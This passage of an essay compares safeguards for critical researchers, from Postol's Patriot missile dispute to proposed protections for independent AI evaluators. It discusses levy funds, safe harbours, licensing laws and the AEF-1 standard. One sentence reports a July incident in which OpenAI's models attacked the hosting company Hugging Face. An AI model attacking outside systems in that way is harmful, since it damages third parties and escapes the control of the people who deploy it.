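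Six physicists did examine the method, at the request of an American Physical Society panel. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) accepted that the cameras were slow and the pictures flat, but concluded that this did not matter for misses as large as those Postol and Lewis had counted. They also thought the fastest visible object fell at the speed expected of a warhead, which answered the objection that Postol and Lewis had been following debris. They rejected Postol and Lewis's claim that air friction alone could explain why the Scuds glowed so brightly. One of the six supported the overall conclusions but had reservations about the identification of the warheads.

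Their simplest argument does not rely on statistics. The Army's 59% success rate implied 18 failures among all 44 Scuds. Postol and Lewis had 19 failures even when counting only the engagements with a flash on the ground or extensive damage, and that left 25 other Scuds. Patriots would have had to succeed against nearly all of those 25 for the Army to be almost right. Sullivan and colleagues did not remeasure the tapes, so they could not vouch for each score, but a few scoring mistakes would not make the Army's figure correct.

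### What the auditors concluded about the Army

The auditors criticized the Army at least as strongly as they criticized Postol. They told the House committee in April 1992 that the two main documents behind the 70% claim did not support it. One was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed, and in several instances operators had reported destroying more Scuds than Iraq had launched. The other was based on the assumption that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground. The inspection in Saudi Arabia had depended largely on one engineer, who worked there for 24 days and often reached craters after crews had filled them in.

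GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. For another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Army had not collected the data needed to calculate the true rate, so the report did not present 9% as that rate. Israeli officials later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

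Postol was therefore right that the official figures were far too high, the claim that mattered most for policy. His tapes do not prove that the Patriot destroyed nothing, since they covered at most two-thirds of the engagements. A joint study of the tapes and the Army's secret records might have settled that question. The American Physical Society offered to conduct one in 1994, but the Pentagon declined, saying it would add little. Until then, the fullest official assessment had come from the Army's Patriot office with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis.

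Several safeguards protected Postol. He was a full professor, so losing his clearance would have hurt him without ending his career. His evidence had been broadcast on television, so neither the Army nor Raytheon could withdraw it. A congressional chairman made the threat public, and the auditors could read secret files that Postol could not cite. The correction still came too late for some decisions. MIT Technology Review reports that Congress, convinced by the Patriot's apparent success, doubled its funding for national missile defence.

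Postol's second dispute began in 2000, when he wrote to the White House alleging fraud in tests of another missile defence system. The Pentagon's missile defence office classified his letter. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) recounts that three investigators then came to his office without an appointment. Dao's *M.I.T. Physicist Says Pentagon Is Trying to Silence Him* (*New York Times*, July 2001) reports that this time he also fell out with MIT, over how far the university had to cooperate with the Pentagon's investigators. A university's obligations under government contracts may conflict with its duty to defend a professor.

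### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it preserved | What it depended on | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure and faculty self-government | The jobs of many US professors in the 1950s | Universities willing to respect their own rules | Junior staff; professors whose universities treated party membership as a cause for dismissal |
| Courts | Sweezy's liberty; teachers' freedom from vague loyalty rules | Independent judges, and money and time to sue | Relief took 3 years for Sweezy and 18 for New York's teachers |
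| Self-governing academy | A veto on Nuzhdin; Sakharov's membership | A secret ballot, and a state unwilling to punish everyone | Lysenko's election in 1939; Sakharov's exile |
| Usefulness to the state | Probably much of Soviet physics | The state's need for weapons | Open publication, choice of subject, and critics of the weapons |
| Refuge abroad | The work of some 2,000 scholars or more | Visas, sponsors and an established reputation | About 94% of the Emergency Committee's applicants |
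| Other funders and endowments | A few gun researchers; several months of Harvard's research | Donors' interests and unrestricted money | Large programmes and long disputes |
| Written right to speak | More freedom to give interviews in Canada | A union and a grievance procedure | Fear of retaliation for criticising a department |
| Public evidence and outside review | Postol's findings on the Patriot | Recordings that the Army did not control, and interest in Congress | The Army's scores for individual Scuds, which stayed secret |

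The table probably makes the safeguards look better than they were, because people who survived left more evidence. Sakharov wrote memoirs, and Postol's opponents answered him in journals and at a public hearing. Schrecker found much less evidence about professors whom universities quietly let go in the 1950s, because both sides often kept silent in the hope that the professor could find another job. The Emergency Committee is a rare exception because it counted the people it could not help. No comparable count exists of engineers who noticed in 1991 that the Patriot was missing its targets and decided not to write about it.

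## Applying those protections to AI evaluation

Most of the protections that legislators and researchers have proposed for AI evaluators would restrain AI companies. Few would restrain a government, and some would give it new powers over evaluators. A university group may need protection from both companies and governments.

### A levy on developers

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one if it dislikes the result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could try another agency if one refused the top grade. They propose that developers instead pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid similar fees towards the government's review of their products.

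Nobody has built such a fund for AI, so the sums in this example are invented. Five developers each pay $20 million a year into the fund. It spends part of that $100 million on a test of a medical chatbot, and a university hospital team wins the work with a bid of $900,000.

| Step | What happens | How a government could intervene | How a company could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | A law sets the fee, and a public body approves the fund's budget | Cut the fee or reject the budget | Lobby for a lower fee, or refuse to pay and go to court |
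| Division | The administrator splits the money between tests, repeat tests, methods and training, public reports and overheads | Appoint an administrator who avoids some subjects | Little direct influence |
| Choice of evaluator | A committee compares the bidders' plans, then their prices | Suspend the team's licence | Object that the team has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill |
| Testing | The company gives access, and an arbitrator settles disputes | Declare some of the information secret | Delay, or supply incomplete data |
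| Payment | The team gets $300,000 each for the data, the evidence and the final assessment | Order a review of the team's work | Dispute the findings, but not withhold the money |

The design protects well against pressure from companies. The team's pay would not depend on its conclusion. The team could also report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company could not pass by withholding data. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test.

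The fund offers weaker protection against a government. One of its models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States and is funded by fees that those companies must pay. Congress tried to protect the board's members from dismissal, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Securities and Exchange Commission must be able to remove them at will. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the commission removed the board's chairman. The board does collect its fees directly, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can spend its drug fees only as Congress's annual spending laws allow. A fund for AI evaluators would be safer if it copied the board's fee arrangement.

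The Health Effects Institute in Boston, another of the models, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees oversee and review its research. In the 1990s, industry groups and some members of Congress attacked a Harvard study that linked air pollution to earlier deaths. Harvard gave its data to the institute, whose reanalysis confirmed the main finding in 2000. Critics found it hard to dismiss a result that industry had helped to pay for. Joint funding makes it harder for either side to control the work, but either could still cripple the institute by withdrawing its money.

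University groups might benefit most from the part of the fund reserved for methods and training, which would award open, time-limited grants. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could compete for this kind of money, which is a reason for other people to write the rules.

### Permission to test

Funding does not help evaluators if the company they are studying closes their accounts. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the agreement did not require closing the accounts.

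A safe harbour would settle such questions in advance. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts, and more than 350 people signed a letter in support. According to Princeton CITP, a workshop run by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton also highlighted the need for legal protection. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI's trustworthiness, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' own terms of use. Only the companies or a new law could remove that obstacle.

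The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign it promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, and not to retaliate legally or technically against those who follow basic rules. But signing is voluntary, Meta refused, and each developer sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators.

A safe harbour needs to cover publication as well as testing. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had gathered data for reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for what it had published, and X appealed. A safe harbour from X would have prevented this lawsuit, but it would not have stopped the State Department from trying to deport the centre's head. A safe harbour binds only whoever offers it, and no government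 has offered evaluators an equivalent promise about visas or grants.

### European data and public computers

Since October 2025, university researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online services under the EU's Digital Services Act, without needing the company's permission. They apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many of these companies have their European base there. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, keep the data secure, and explain why the request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research. The company can object that it lacks the data, or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. This procedure is similar to the arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues want for AI.

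The data-access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act has limited reach because legislators wrote it for social media and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission classes the chatbot, or its search function, as such a service. It concerns data about how a service operates and affects people, and gives no right to test an unreleased model.

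The EU's Digital Services Act is also a political target. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, who had helped create the law, from entering the country. A foreign researcher at an American university might therefore hesitate to use a right that the EU gives her.

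Public computing facilities can replace some company credits. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia processors, could run large tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can't take back a model a university has already downloaded. But public computers can't run models that exist only on their developers' servers, so researchers need credits or cash to test those. When NSF launched a trial of a national AI research facility in January 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for work that included AI evaluation.

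The other weakness is government control, since NSF ran that trial and also terminated grants in 2025. New York's Empire AI computing centre is harder for one government to close because the state, private donors and a group of universities fund it together.

### The forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR, published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, among them Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

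- evaluators must be independent of the companies and have full editorial control;
- each company should host several organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree;
- evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions;
- companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding must survive such findings;
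- evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff.

The letter is stricter than the companies' practice. It rules out evaluators that have other significant business with AI companies, yet on the same day Anthropic named a firm owned by Accenture, which also sells services based on Claude. The letter does not cover government pressure, so a company could meet all five of its conditions and still obey an official who told it to withhold a model from a particular evaluator.

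The forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. METR, SecureBio and the evaluation group Transluce have started to use it. In November, Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the paper on industrial selection, criticised the forum's ties to AI companies, and people involved pointed him to AEF-1 in response. He published his criticism of AEF-1 on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

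He objects that the checklist covers only employment by the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who recently left the company or are negotiating a job there. In METR's review of Anthropic before the company sold shares to the public, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the form correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the talks, and AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose conflicts. But he is right that the checklist should cover recent employment and job talks. The scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would be a small burden on evaluators, since it would require disclosure without banning experienced people. Someone in active job talks with the company should not work on its evaluation.

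AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. If Anthropic still holds a stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The forum could fix this omission by aligning AEF-1 with its own letter, which opposes ownership or governance of evaluators by any leading AI company.

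Donors' investments are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman complains that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could ask the largest donors to declare large holdings, but banning all such holdings would exclude many foundations and university endowments, which often own technology shares.

His objection about future access is the most serious because disclosure does not solve it. METR has admitted that its need for good relations influenced its decisions. If a company does not invite a critic back, nobody can prove why. Someone other than the company would have to choose the next evaluator, as the committee would under the pooled fund.

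### Who is independent enough?

Bak-Coleman's first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), maps links between the forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its donors support work on risks from advanced AI. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He notes exceptions, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, and does not claim that the map is complete. The map shows connections, but not whether they changed any evaluation's results.

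The Trump administration has made similar complaints for different reasons. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators were too close to the leading companies. METR had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that former company employees are well suited to the work.

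The concern is reasonable. The test in METR's own policy is whether an outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and for many people a marriage to a future board member could meet that test. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers often share ideas about which risks matter, and that this "monoculture" might lead them to overlook ordinary failures that don't fit those ideas, such as bad medical advice.

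But the White House also favoured letting the industry police itself, and a company's own staff have closer ties to it than METR does. An official who objects to METR's ties but accepts a company's own tests is not applying a consistent standard of independence. Other possible evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, depends on government work. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would give the job to rivals. University researchers often take company money, and the government has accused their institutions of political bias.

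If any tie were enough to disqualify an evaluator, an official could reject anyone whose findings they disliked. A fairer rule would specify in advance which ties require disclosure and which require stepping aside, and would apply equally to critics and supporters of the industry.

### Licences for evaluators

Several governments have begun to put such rules into law. Some of these laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a state designates or licenses to check AI systems.

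| Measure | Status | What it requires | Who approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; application rules due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing from developers | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits start in 2028 | A yearly outside audit of large developers | No licensing body; the developer hires the auditor |
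| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to committee | A yearly audit of large developers; ongoing assessment of the very largest | The developer for the audit; a Commerce Department official licenses assessors |

University groups can qualify as IVOs in California. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes an "academic institution" in its definition of an AI auditor, and the agency can designate an auditor as an IVO. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as a voluntary framework, and no developer has to hire an IVO. A university might therefore spend months on paperwork to be designated and still attract no clients.

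Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. A university group could meet those conditions as written, but one that depended on the developer's grants probably could not.

The federal bill, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would apply the yearly audit to developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Depending on how officials interpret this rule, a university could be ineligible if its endowment owned shares in the developer. The developer could also forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, and it would publish the report itself, with redactions.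 These terms might suit an accounting firm, but they would make it very hard for a doctoral student to base a thesis on the work.

This creates a new way to exert political control over evaluators. California can suspend an IVO for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. That wording would cover a dishonest evaluator, but an official could also use it against an honest one after a controversial finding, and the law does not itself guarantee a hearing or appeal. An earlier version, described in California Assembly's *SB 813*, gave the power to a separate commission, but the enacted law gives it to an agency under the governor. In Ohio, a pending bill would have the elected attorney general issue voluntary licences.

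The federal bill concentrates power further. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses assessors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Because assessors' findings could lead to a suspension, both companies and officials would have strong reasons to care who held a licence. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers of the most advanced models, and its sponsors name Illinois's law as one they want to displace.

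Companies would save money by following one set of rules instead of the emerging patchwork that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. But evaluators who lost a federal licence could no longer turn to Illinois for work on its required audits. As safeguards, the bill would require officials to consult the public on the licensing rules and Congress's auditors to report each year on whether assessors were independent of the industry, though not on whether they were independent of the government.

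Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a private body could issue the licences, much as the non-profit ABET accredits engineering degrees. That would help, though governments can influence private accreditors too. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to act against university accreditors whose standards required what he considered unlawful discrimination. An accreditor that loses federal recognition can no longer qualify colleges for federal student aid.

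Under all three measures, an unlicensed researcher could still test any product on sale and publish the result. But companies might stop giving access to anyone without a licence, or courts and buyers might ignore other people's findings. Legislators could reduce these risks by stating that research access does not require a licence and by giving evaluators a hearing before suspension. The federal discussion draft of June 2026, by contrast, offered immunity from most lawsuits only to licensed bodies, which would have left the typical university group as exposed as before.

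### What universities could set up themselves

*Toward University AI Testing Stations* (Robbins, 2026) proposes that scholars at public universities test models in their own fields and publish every result, including failures. Its precedent is the agricultural experiment station. American states began funding these stations in the nineteenth century, partly because farmers could not tell whether a bag of fertiliser contained what was listed on its label. An 1887 law extended federal support to every state. Congress later distributed most of this federal money by formula, which makes it harder for an official to cut off a university over a single finding.

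Those universities also faced pressure. In 1943 Iowa State College published a pamphlet arguing that margarine compared well with butter. Dairy farmers protested, and the college's president withdrew it for revision. The economist Theodore Schultz resigned as head of department and moved to Chicago, where he later won a Nobel Prize. An AI station that depended on its state legislature could face the same pressure if it criticised a large local employer or corrected a politically popular claim.

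A shared centre can still spread the costs of computing and specialist staff. Virginia State University hosts FRAME, a project organised by two of Kalkar's co-authors that offers shared facilities and methods for studying how people use AI in practice. If several universities owned such a centre, testing could continue even if one of them had its funding frozen.

Researchers also need their own lawyers, because a university's lawyers represent the university, which may prefer to settle. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has helped climate researchers with lawsuits and demands for their emails since 2011. A similar fund could serve AI evaluators, whose cases would probably also involve terms of use and trade secrets.

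Bridge funding would keep a team together during a dispute. Suppose 20 groups each cost $40,000 a month and agree to cover one another's costs for up to six months. If two lose their grants in a year, the pool pays 2 × 6 × $40,000 = $480,000, which is $24,000 per group, or 5% of a group's annual budget. If the government freezes ten groups' grants at once, the pool pays $2.4 million. Political disputes tend to cause several groups to lose funding at the same time, so the pool would need members in several countries or a foundation behind it. Federal grants generally cannot finance such reserves, so universities or donors would have to pay the contributions.

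A university could also employ research engineers on long contracts and charge their time to several grants, so that losing one grant would not end an engineer's job. The university would bear the risk of lost funding, and few universities can match company salaries. But an engineer with a five-year contract is less likely to leave during a funding freeze.

Partners abroad can hold copies of the tests and run them if the American group can't. A German university could use the EU's data rules, while its American partner tested products first released in the United States. The partners would need to agree on methods, and could start from the step-by-step advice that NAAIMES (2026), the network of ten government AI institutes, has written for outside evaluators on choosing, running and debugging a test. But the Pentagon is already scrutinising universities' foreign partnerships, so working with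 partners abroad could put a university's defence grants at risk.

### Could others do the work instead?

Non-profits and government institutes have some advantages over universities. METR has raised more money than a university group could expect, and can employ full-time engineers who don't have to teach or finish a thesis. Government institutes can handle classified information about weapons. Both can test models before release under terms that universities would struggle to accept. A small team with secure computers is better suited than a laboratory with many students to testing a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

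They would be worse at finding failures that depend on knowledge of a particular profession or place. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, argues for letting doctors, lawyers, journalists and ordinary users around the world report faults, alongside the companies' own tests. Universities already employ many of these specialists. A small evaluation firm could hire a physician, but it could not easily keep experts in asthma, tax law and Kiswahili on staff.

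If academic groups closed, METR and government institutes would also have to train more of their own staff, because they recruit people taught at universities. Their work would also get less independent checking. If a licensed firm declared a chatbot safe for patients, a hospital researcher with an ordinary account could test that claim, as the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health. Another licensed firm would have the skill to test it, but might hesitate to contradict the first in front of the official who licenses them both.
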